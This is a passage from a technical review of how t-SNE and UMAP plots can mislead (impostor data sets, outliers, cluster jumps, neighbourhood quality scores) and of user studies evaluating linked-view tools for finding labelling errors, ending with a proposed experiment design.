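Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot can't reveal how well separated they are in the data. Their proof adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance $d_{ij}^2$ between two different items. In the formula for t-SNE's neighbour probabilities, this changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} .$$

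The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term and cancels, so the perplexity search finds the same widths and each layout's loss is unchanged. One way to add the constant is to give each item its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that item and zero for all others. Any two items then differ in two extra coordinates, and each adds $C/2$ to their squared distance.

Suppose the data form two clusters, with each item at distance 1 from others in its own cluster and 3 from those in the other. The silhouette score is $(3-1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Adding $C = 100$ to the squared distance between every pair of items changes the distances to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{109} \approx 10.44$, and the score drops to 0.04. t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plots, even though the clusters have almost disappeared from the data.

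Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered data set has "impostors", data sets that give the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity but have a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from that of the real data, although a table of the distances between its points before projection showed much weaker clusters. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both data sets, but in different positions.

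The impostor's plot still shows correctly which points are near each other, because adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order. This property can be useful, since random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance and so has little effect on a t-SNE plot. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in their plots than in the original gene data, and concluded that the original distances may not be worth preserving. That is a good argument when the question is which groups exist, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how clearly a network separates two classes.

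Nearly identical data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues took 200 items that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different plots, and UMAP was just as unstable. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so real datasets can have this problem too.

Adding a single item can also distort a plot. In one test, 400 items formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. The researchers then added one item at the average of all the others. In so many dimensions, random items are further from each other than from their average, so the new item became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The two clusters then disappeared from the plot. UMAP was less affected by one such item, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

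A cluster's tightness in the plot is also unreliable, because t-SNE adapts the width $\sigma_i$ to each item's surroundings. If the distances within one cluster are ten times those within another, the widths are also about ten times as large, and the neighbour probabilities are nearly the same. The plot then shows the loose cluster about as tightly packed as the compact one, so a user can't judge neural collapse from it. The ratio $V$ from the section on distance avoids this problem because it is computed from the feature vectors.

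For distances and density, Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which arranges the dots so that their distances match the original ones as closely as possible. They also mention densMAP, a version of UMAP designed to preserve density. But the cell types overlapped heavily in Lause and colleagues' PCA plots, so a user who needs to see both groups and distances will usually need two plots.

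### Outliers

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the gap between it and the rest of the data, divided by the largest distance between any two other items (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot of many items, this number can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments, it rarely exceeded 0.2.

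t-SNE limits how far an outlier's dot can sit from the others. It includes an averaging step to handle outliers, which gives even a very remote item's pairs at least $1/2n$ of the total probability. As the item's dot moves away from the others on the plane, its similarities there shrink towards zero. The attraction then outweighs the repulsion and pulls the dot back.

In a test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. In a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 1,100 outliers hardly affected the topic clusters in the t-SNE plot. Adding just 220 items near the middle of the data halved the silhouette score, a measure of how well clusters are separated.

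Jeon and colleagues nevertheless rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, citing a user study by Xia and colleagues in which these methods worked best for that task. Both findings can be true because an item just outside a cluster is a different kind of outlier from one that is far from everything. An isolated dot is a good reason to open an image, but the data may contain outliers even if the plot shows no isolated dots.

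### Jumps between clusters

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied where items between two groups end up in a plot. They held all the existing dots in place, added one new item, and found the position for its dot that gave the lowest loss. By moving the new item gradually through the data, they could see how its dot would move across the plot. This is an approximation, since adding an item actually shifts all the dots, but removing one item from 5,000 changed the layouts by only 3% to 4%.

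In their example, the data form two overlapping clusters, and the new item moves in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Its dot stays near the first cluster until somewhere between 47% and 48% of the way, then jumps to the second. Near the midpoint, the loss has two separate low points, one by each cluster, and a tiny change in the item can change which is lower. PCA has no such jumps, because its formula moves a dot smoothly as the item changes.

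Liu and colleagues call these jumps overconfidence-inducing because they make overlapping groups look separate. In linked plots, they can also create false conflicts. For example, two x-ray images with almost the same moderately noisy background could have nearly identical features and still appear in different clusters of the feature view.

A second kind of jump occurs when the perplexity is too low. The objective function then has many local minima, dots get stuck in them, and the plot breaks up into small clusters that don't exist in the data. Someone who finds two subgroups within a class, such as Rauber and colleagues' light and dark digits, should therefore check whether the subgroups remain at a higher perplexity.

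Liu and colleagues tested their method on features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They plotted the network's test photographs together with pictures of textures, which belong to none of its ten classes. Some textures landed inside neat clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In the original feature space, these textures resembled both the photographs and the other textures, so their membership in the clusters was much less certain than it looked in the plot.

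To find such items, Liu and colleagues compute a perturbation score, which measures how far an item's dot moves when the item changes moderately. In three clusters, a randomly chosen texture had a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. An outlier detector based on a nonlinear version of PCA reached 70%. The perturbation score also tended to be high when the network's class probabilities were spread over several classes, so a linked prediction view could give some of the same warning without extra computation.

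Computing the exact score took 35 seconds per item on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 items. Approximating the score and using a first pass to select suspicious items cut the average to 0.47 seconds per item, or about 40 minutes in total. A separate score for the small false clusters took 16 seconds for all 5,000 items.

### Data without close neighbours

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) examines data in which all items are roughly the same distance apart. If the distances are exactly equal, every pair has the same probability $p_{ij}$. Putting all the dots on the same point makes every $q_{ij}$ equal too, so the cost is zero. The only other way to reach zero is to space the dots equally far apart, which is possible in a plane for at most three dots. With four or more items, the best t-SNE plot is therefore a single point.

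They prove a similar result for random points on a sphere in very many dimensions, where distances are nearly equal. If all the widths $\sigma_i$ have the same fixed value, the best plot squeezes almost all the dots into a tiny region. In practice, the perplexity setting shrinks the widths until small differences in distance matter, and the program usually stops before it finds the best layout. Nearly equidistant items can therefore produce the varied pictures that Bergam and colleagues found, instead of a single point.

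A test with 1,000 points on a sphere in 20 dimensions is closer to what a user might see. Li and Mossel left a wide gap around the sphere's equator, so the points formed two caps. t-SNE separated the caps correctly, but within each cap a reader could tell almost nothing from the dots' positions about which points were close together in the original 20 dimensions. A feature view might likewise separate two classes well and still be useless for finding subgroups inside them.

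### How common misreading is

Jeon and colleagues searched visualization journals and conferences for visual analytics papers that use projections, and kept 136 of the 312 they found. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Papers on tasks that suit t-SNE or UMAP mostly used an appropriate method, but papers that involved judging distances, density or the separation of classes did so much less often. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and the pattern didn't improve after two popular guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

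The review counts a use as wrong if the method doesn't suit the task, even if the paper's conclusion was right. It also counts using t-SNE to find outliers as correct, though Bergam and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were for unsuitable tasks too. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 papers from outside computer science, in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and also found that misinterpretation was common.

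Interviews with 12 people who regularly use projections suggest some reasons. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything else. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups, and four of the 12 had done so without understanding what the settings do. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on projection methods, five of whom blamed the excellent software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods seem harder to use.

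In the 2025 version of their paper, Jeon, Park and colleagues proposed, "with some reluctance", that a program should choose the projection and its settings. This would protect users who don't know the methods, and the program would not favour attractive plots unless its score rewarded them. But the 2026 revision gives more weight to the disadvantages. People who never choose a projection may not learn to recognise a bad one. They may also settle for one supposedly best plot, although understanding the data often requires comparing several. And since different tasks need different projections, the program would first need information about what the user wants to read from the plot.

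The revision therefore suggests automating the tedious parts, such as trying out settings, while warning users about unsuitable choices and leaving the final decision to them. For now, it recommends four steps: decide on the task, choose a method and a quality score that suit it, search for settings that improve the score, and mark the dots that the projection places badly. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents a software package for inspecting such distortions on the plot.

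### Trustworthiness and continuity

Trustworthiness and continuity are two common quality scores for neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness is low if the plot puts items together that are not neighbours in the data, and continuity is low if it separates items that are. With $N$ items and $k$ neighbours for each, *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formulas as

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} (r_{ij} - k),$$

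$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} (\hat r_{ij} - k).$$

$U_k(i)$ contains the items that are among the $k$ nearest to item $i$ in the plot but not in the original space, and $V_k(i)$ contains those that are among the $k$ nearest in the original space but not in the plot. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest item to $i$ in the original space, 2 if second nearest, and so on, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the corresponding rank in the plot. A perfect score is 1, and the factor in front scales the worst possible score to 0 if $k$ is less than half of $N$.

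A plot can have a high trustworthiness score even if it gets every item's nearest neighbours wrong. For example, with 1,000 items and $k = 10$, the ten dots nearest to each item's dot might all belong to its 11th to 20th nearest neighbours. The penalties for each item would then add up to only $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$, out of a maximum of $10 \times 1{,}969 / 2 = 9{,}845$, so the trustworthiness would be $1 - 55/9{,}845 \approx 0.994$. A random layout would score about 0.5.

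In linked plots, low trustworthiness in the feature view means that items may appear close together even though the network represents them differently. Low continuity means that the view may separate similar items, which can look like a conflict with the other views. Both scores are averages over all items, so a user investigating one suspicious dot should look at that dot's own penalties. The choice of $k$ affects both scores, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* notes that it is unclear whether $k$ should match the perplexity.

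### Comparing neighbours without a plot

A user can avoid projection errors altogether by comparing an item's nearest neighbours in the original spaces. Let $N_F(i)$ be the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ by feature vector and $N_P(i)$ the $k$ nearest by prediction vector. Their overlap is

$$O_{FP}(i) = \frac{\text{number of items in both } N_F(i) \text{ and } N_P(i)}{k}.$$

*EpiVECS* averages this share over all items to compare the original data with a projection. Neither space has to be a plot, so the same formula can also compare labels with features, or labels with predictions.

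In an invented example with 1,000 x-ray images and $k = 10$, a program returns these neighbours for one image:

| Space | Ten nearest images |
|---|---|
| Features | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Predictions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 |
| Labels | 3, 5, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 |

The feature and prediction lists share seven of their ten images, so their overlap is 0.7. Two random lists would have an average overlap of $10/999$, or about 0.01. The label list shares only images 3 and 5 with each of the other lists, an overlap of 0.2. The features and predictions seem to agree with each other but not with the label, so a user might suspect that the label is wrong.

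But ties may make the label list misleading. Suppose 30 images (1 to 8, 11, and 14 to 34) have exactly the same label vector as this one. All 30 are at distance zero, and the program has picked ten of them arbitrarily. Eight of the ten feature neighbours are among the 30, but a random choice of ten from the 30 would include only $8 \times 10/30 \approx 2.7$ of these eight on average. The apparent conflict comes entirely from how the program broke the ties.

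Keeping all the tied images fixes this. If $\delta$ is the label distance of the tenth nearest image, the corrected overlap is the fraction of the ten feature neighbours whose label distance is at most $\delta$. Here $\delta$ is zero and the corrected overlap is $8/10 = 0.8$. It is also 0.8 for predictions, because images 1 to 7 and image 11 have the same labels. The overlap expected by chance also rises, to $30/999$, or about 3%. If 300 images shared the label vector, it would be about 30%, so an overlap of 0.4 would mean little.

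When every item has exactly one class, all other members of an item's class tie as its nearest neighbours by label, and the corrected overlap is the share of its feature neighbours with the same class. This is the neighbourhood hit for one item, computed in the original space instead of the plot. The corrected overlap fails if the class has fewer than ten other members. The tenth nearest item by label then belongs to another class, and because all other classes are equally far away, the whole collection counts as tied and every item in the class gets a perfect score of 1. For such classes, counting only the feature neighbours with the same label avoids this problem.

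Multi-label data can have a milder form of this problem. If only four images have the same label vector and 50 others differ on one attribute, the tied set contains 54 images, and the overlap counts exact matches and one-attribute differences equally. Another measure avoids the cut-off by averaging the number of attributes on which the image differs from its ten feature neighbours. The user can compare this average with the image's average difference from all other images.

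Predictions rarely tie exactly, but confident scores nearly do. If 200 images have scores within a thousandth of 0 or 1 on every attribute and lead to the same decisions, tiny differences determine which ten are nearest. Treating scores within a small tolerance as tied avoids this. It also helps to check the feature space for images that appear in hundreds of neighbour lists, like the item that Bergam and colleagues placed at the centre of their data. The user can learn little about any particular neighbour from such an image, and removing it may change many of the lists.

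## How the designs have been tested with users

Neighbour lists and quality scores can show whether a plot is faithful to the data, but not whether it helps anyone find a mistake. For that, researchers need to study people using the plots. They have collected four kinds of evidence:

- Case studies: people who know a system well, often its designers, use it on real data and describe what they found.
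- Expert interviews: specialists in the subject try the system and give their opinion of it.
- Satisfaction ratings: users score features such as zooming or ease of learning on a numerical scale.
- Controlled experiments: users work on set tasks under conditions that the researchers vary, such as different designs, and the researchers measure how accurate and how fast they are.

A case study can show that a tool is able to help. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) compare a case study to an existence proof in mathematics, which needs only one example. To show that a tool helps on average, researchers need many cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it. Interviews can show whether a tool fits the way specialists work, and ratings can show which controls annoy people. A controlled experiment can show that one design leads to more correct answers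 than another, but only for the tasks and people tested.

Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers on interactive visualization for machine learning, published between 2010 and 2022. All 52 contained a case study or a usage scenario, 34 reported users' opinions, and only eight measured users' performance. Several teams had a few experts help design a system and then asked the same experts to evaluate it. The review covers only tools meant to help people change a model or its data, so the proportions may differ for other kinds of tools.

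Small studies of this kind are still common. *MLMC* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing multi-label classifiers, describes a test in which six users thought aloud while doing tasks and then filled in usability questionnaires. Among the designs in earlier sections, LatentFlow had one user, a chemist. Meng and colleagues did not have users search for conflicts with class-constrained t-SNE. Bäuerle and colleagues measured how many labels ten people corrected, but did not give them another tool for comparison.

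### Scientists' opinions of the x-ray system

Huang and colleagues evaluated the x-ray system with case studies, interviews and ratings. In the case studies, three people used the system remotely through a web browser. Two were scientists who had used deep learning on x-ray data, and the third was a graduate student who had worked on the network.

Their clearest success was finding the naming error for the two cubic lattices. The first clue came from a matrix of correlations between attributes. In the labels, BCC was correlated with other attributes in the usual way, but in the predictions all its correlations were zero. The team examined the lattices in the three scatter plots only after seeing this. The case therefore shows that the whole system can lead users to a code error, but not that they needed the linked views to find it.

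Huang and colleagues then interviewed the same two scientists, one of whom is a co-author of the paper. After a thorough introduction, the scientists explored the data freely. They called the linking between the views "extremely important and well-executed" because it let them follow a line of reasoning from one view to the next. They also found it easy to search for outliers and test hypotheses by grouping images, and said the tool had revealed limitations and biases in the training data.

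The users wanted features from other layers and more control over the plots, including other layouts and the ability to rotate them. Rotating a flat plot could help a user line up clusters in two views. The users also said that the panel for studying groups took some training to use and interpret.

The two scientists' praise is weak evidence that other scientists would benefit, since both had contributed to the case studies and one had helped write the paper. Their description of their usual work is more informative. They searched records through database-like interfaces that didn't cover the network's predictions. The system therefore met a real need, but a simple table of images with their labels and predictions would have met part of it.

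### Students' ratings

Eleven graduate students in computer science also tried the system. All of them knew about visualization and interface design, and six had experience with deep learning. An instructor explained the images, the attributes and the interface, and the students explored the system for about ten minutes. They then did two tasks, finding outliers in a group of images and working out how the network handled the attributes in groups of images. Finally, they filled in a standard satisfaction questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 9.

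| Feature | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming and panning | 8.91 | 0.30 |
| Comparing several spaces and examining details | 8.82 | 0.40 |
| Attribute flowers | 8.73 | 0.64 |
| Showing groups and outliers in the scatter plots | 8.45 | 0.52 |
| Showing errors by transparency | 8.27 | 0.79 |
| Suitability for users of all levels | 7.82 | 1.32 |
| Learning to operate the system | 7.18 | 1.17 |

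If the students gave whole numbers, the mean and standard deviation for comparing several spaces imply that nine of them gave a 9 and two gave an 8. With scores this close to the maximum, a better design could hardly score higher. The lower ratings are more useful. Learning to operate the system got the lowest score in the questionnaire, and Huang and colleagues plan to add labels and guidance. The students also commented on clutter when the system labels a large group of images, and asked for a way to add single images to a saved group or remove them.

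Ratings measure whether people like a feature, not whether they read it correctly. The students rated transparency 8.27, although overlapping dots can make errors look larger than they are. The researchers could have tested whether this misled anyone by asking the students which of two regions had the larger errors and checking their answers against the data.

Huang and colleagues do not report task accuracy, completion times or a comparison with another tool, so it is unknown whether the students found the right outliers or would have done as well with a single plot. As computer scientists, the students could judge the controls, but most probably could not tell a mislabelled scattering pattern from an unusual one.

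### When users prefer a tool that doesn't help them more

High ratings would matter more if people reliably preferred the tools that helped them most. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested this with text. Twelve people answered quiz questions about invented company documents with the help of answers written by a language model. The researchers had planted up to two errors in each of these answers. Every participant used four interfaces, in an order that varied between participants:

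| Interface | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspicious sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Two colours for two types of error | 87.5% |
| Two colours and short explanations | 86.9% |

Participants tended to rank interfaces that gave more information as more useful, with explanations ranked highest. The explanations didn't raise accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In an exploratory follow-up, Kamei and colleagues deliberately gave some sentences the wrong highlighting, and accuracy was lower. Highlighted text is very different from a scatter plot, but users might also like a third linked view even if it doesn't improve their answers.

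*DendroMap* (2022) found a similar pattern with images. Its tool arranges images in nested rectangles, each containing a cluster of similar images. Twenty students used both this tool and a grid of images arranged by t-SNE, with different images in each. One of the seven tasks was to find a probable labelling error among the misclassified images of one class. The researchers judged 15 of the 20 choices made with DendroMap to be reasonable, compared with 12 of the 20 made with the grid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

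The students were not significantly faster with either tool on any task, but they rated DendroMap higher on eight of ten questions, including whether they would want to use it again (6.65 against 5.80 out of 7). The labelling task resembles what users of linked views do, but each student had to find only one error per tool, so the study didn't measure how many errors they would miss in a longer search. The grid also preserved neighbourhoods less well than an ordinary t-SNE plot, because it moves images to fill the available space, so it may not have been the strongest alternative to compare with DendroMap.

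### Estimating a model's accuracy from a plot

In two controlled experiments, researchers asked people to judge a classifier's accuracy from a plot. The researchers knew the true accuracy in both.

In *Does the Layout Really Matter?*, Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues (2021) analysed the results of 72 participants recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant saw plots of 400 images from four classes, with a coloured border around each image showing its predicted class. They could zoom and pan, and they used a slider to estimate the percentage of correct predictions. Each person judged three models on pictures of clothing and three on photographs of animals, which gave 432 estimates.

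The researchers made nine kinds of layout with UMAP, varying how much of the original information about the images it used and how strongly it pulled together images with the same predicted class. The layouts ranged from almost random arrangements to tight clusters of one colour. Eight people worked with each kind. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with a plus sign for overestimates.

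| Target accuracy of the model | Clothing | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.9 | +7.6 |
| 75% | −9.8 | −6.0 |
| 100% | −10.9 | −16.0 |

The participants could tell weak models from strong ones, but their estimates were too close to the middle of the scale. They spent 32 seconds per plot on average, and those who took longer tended to be more accurate. Checking a random sample of 100 images from a large collection would take longer, but for a model with 75% accuracy it would give an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/100}$, or about 4.3 percentage points.

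The layout had no significant effect on how large participants' errors were, how long they took or how much they zoomed and panned. Participants also didn't find the plots with clear clusters more helpful or feel more confident with them. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that the overall arrangement hardly mattered because people could zoom in on any part of the plot and check the images there.

With so few people per layout, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants underestimated accuracy by an average of 6.3 points with the layout that used the least information about the images and 1.6 points with the one that used the most, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in these averages. The result applies to estimating a total, which people can do from any representative part of the collection. Someone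 looking for a few wrong labels among 400 images has to find the right part first, and a good layout could help them do so.

In the other experiment, the layout of the plots contained nearly all the information. In *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*, Yang, Tompkin and colleagues showed 32 participants t-SNE plots of the activations in a network's last hidden layer. Each dot was coloured by its true class, and participants saw neither the images nor the predictions. The plots came from different stages of training, so the network's accuracy varied between them. Participants saw them on a monitor or in a virtual reality headset, in two or three dimensions, and could sometimes rotate them or move around them.

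Across 3,320 trials, average errors were typically about 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the display. When participants could move or rotate the plot, their errors fell by an estimated 6% to 19%, but their response times rose by 63% to 102%. A third dimension was more likely to increase errors than reduce them. The scientists who wanted to rotate the x-ray plots might therefore gain little from a three-dimensional version.

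Of the 32 participants, 21 said they had looked at how much the colours mixed, and 17 at how well the classes separated. These strategies work if more accurate networks produce plots with less mixing and clearer separation, as they generally did here. Each participant first practised on eight examples at four levels of accuracy and saw only plots from one data set and one type of network, so they could learn what accuracy a given amount of mixing indicated. The strategies can fail when someone compares plots from different data sets, as they would with Rauber and colleagues' plots of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

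The two experiments show that people can roughly estimate a model's accuracy by checking predictions against images or by looking at how classes mix in a feature view. Neither experiment included linked views or asked participants to find individual errors.

### Do users understand the projection?

Users of a linked system who can read the dots may still give wrong answers because they don't know what t-SNE does with distances, rather than because of a problem with the interface. In August 2026, Xia, Wu and colleagues, in *Model Literacy*, tested the ability to read a plot separately from "model literacy", their term for knowing how the method behind the plot works and how to interpret its output.

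The study recruited 47 university students and kept the responses of 44, excluding those who were unusually fast or slow. The students answered 35 multiple-choice questions with four options each, using plots of 170 wines described by chemical measurements. Some questions only required reading a scatter plot, others tested knowledge of PCA or t-SNE, and the rest required applying that knowledge to a plot.

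| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a scatter plot | 5 | 97.3% |
| Knowledge of PCA | 5 | 67.7% |
| Analysing a PCA plot | 10 | 57.7% |
| Knowledge of t-SNE | 5 | 71.4% |
| Analysing a t-SNE plot | 10 | 56.8% |

In one t-SNE question, students saw two wines marked on the plot and had to judge from their positions whether the distance between them was above average, about average, below average or impossible to determine. The question tests whether students know how unreliable long distances are in a t-SNE plot, so a student who reads both positions correctly can still get it wrong.

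Students who knew more about a method also tended to analyse its plots better, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. Xia and colleagues suggest that people can rely less on explicit knowledge of t-SNE because it is more intuitive. The students did answer the t-SNE analysis questions faster, spending 36 seconds on each compared with 67 for PCA, but they were no more accurate. They may have found t-SNE plots easy to read without always reading them correctly.

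The correlations don't prove that learning about a method improves analysis, because able or motivated students may do well on both kinds of question. The knowledge questions always came first, so they may also have reminded students of facts they needed later. With only five questions per method, the knowledge scores were not very reliable, particularly for PCA. But random error usually weakens a correlation, so it is unlikely to have produced these.

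In the evaluation of the x-ray system, six of the eleven students had experience with deep learning, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether any of them understood t-SNE. Even if they had recorded wrong answers, they couldn't have told whether the linking or a misunderstanding of the projection caused them. A short test of users' knowledge of t-SNE would help separate these causes.

### An experiment on the benefit of three linked views

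No study described so far compares three linked views with simpler displays of the same information. An experiment could do this by planting wrong labels in a collection and giving people three tools to find them:

- Three linked views: the label, feature and prediction views, as in the x-ray system.
- A single coloured plot: the feature view alone, with each dot's fill showing its label and its outline showing the prediction. For multi-label data, the user would choose one attribute at a time.
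- A sorted list: the items without any plot, ordered by how strongly the prediction contradicts the label.

All three tools should use the same network, and clicking on an item in any of them should open the same window, with the image, its labels and its scores. Otherwise, one tool might get better results because of better predictions or larger pictures.

The researchers would first have experts check the original labels, so that participants who correct a real mistake don't lose points for it. They would plant two types of error in the labels of images held out of training. For scattered errors, they would change the labels of single images that have little in common. A sorted list should work well for these. For grouped errors, they would give many similar images the same wrong label and add some errors of the same type to the training data. The network would then repeat the wrong label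 for part of the group, as with the placeholder pages among the scanned documents, so a plot might reveal images that the list ranks low.

Each participant would use all three tools, with a different set of images and the same time limit for each. The order of the tools and their pairing with the image sets should vary between participants to balance out the effects of practice and fatigue. Different participants should see t-SNE plots from different random starts, because an unusually good layout could make a tool look better than it is. Testing participants' knowledge of t-SNE several days earlier would show whether people need to understand the projection to benefit from the plots.

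The main score should be the number of errors a person corrects minus the number they introduce. Someone who corrects 40 of 60 planted errors but changes 10 correct labels to wrong ones would score 30. Researchers should report results for scattered and grouped errors separately, along with the time taken to find each error. They could also collect satisfaction ratings to see whether people prefer the tool they do best with.

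If users did better with the linked views than with the list, but no better than with the single plot, that would suggest that seeing the features helps but three separate views aren't needed. If they did better with the linked views than with either alternative, adding a condition with the same three plots but no linking would show whether the highlighting caused the improvement. Using everyday photographs would make it possible to recruit enough people, and a smaller study with x-ray scientists could then test whether the result holds for specialist images.

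The number of participants depends on how much people's results vary. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference between two tools worth detecting, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across participants. With two planned comparisons, a 2.5% significance level for each and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the experiment needs roughly

$$n \approx (2.24 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

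people. If the net gain, as a share of the planted errors, differs between tools with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 38 participants. With eleven, as in the x-ray study, the difference would have to be about 19 points.
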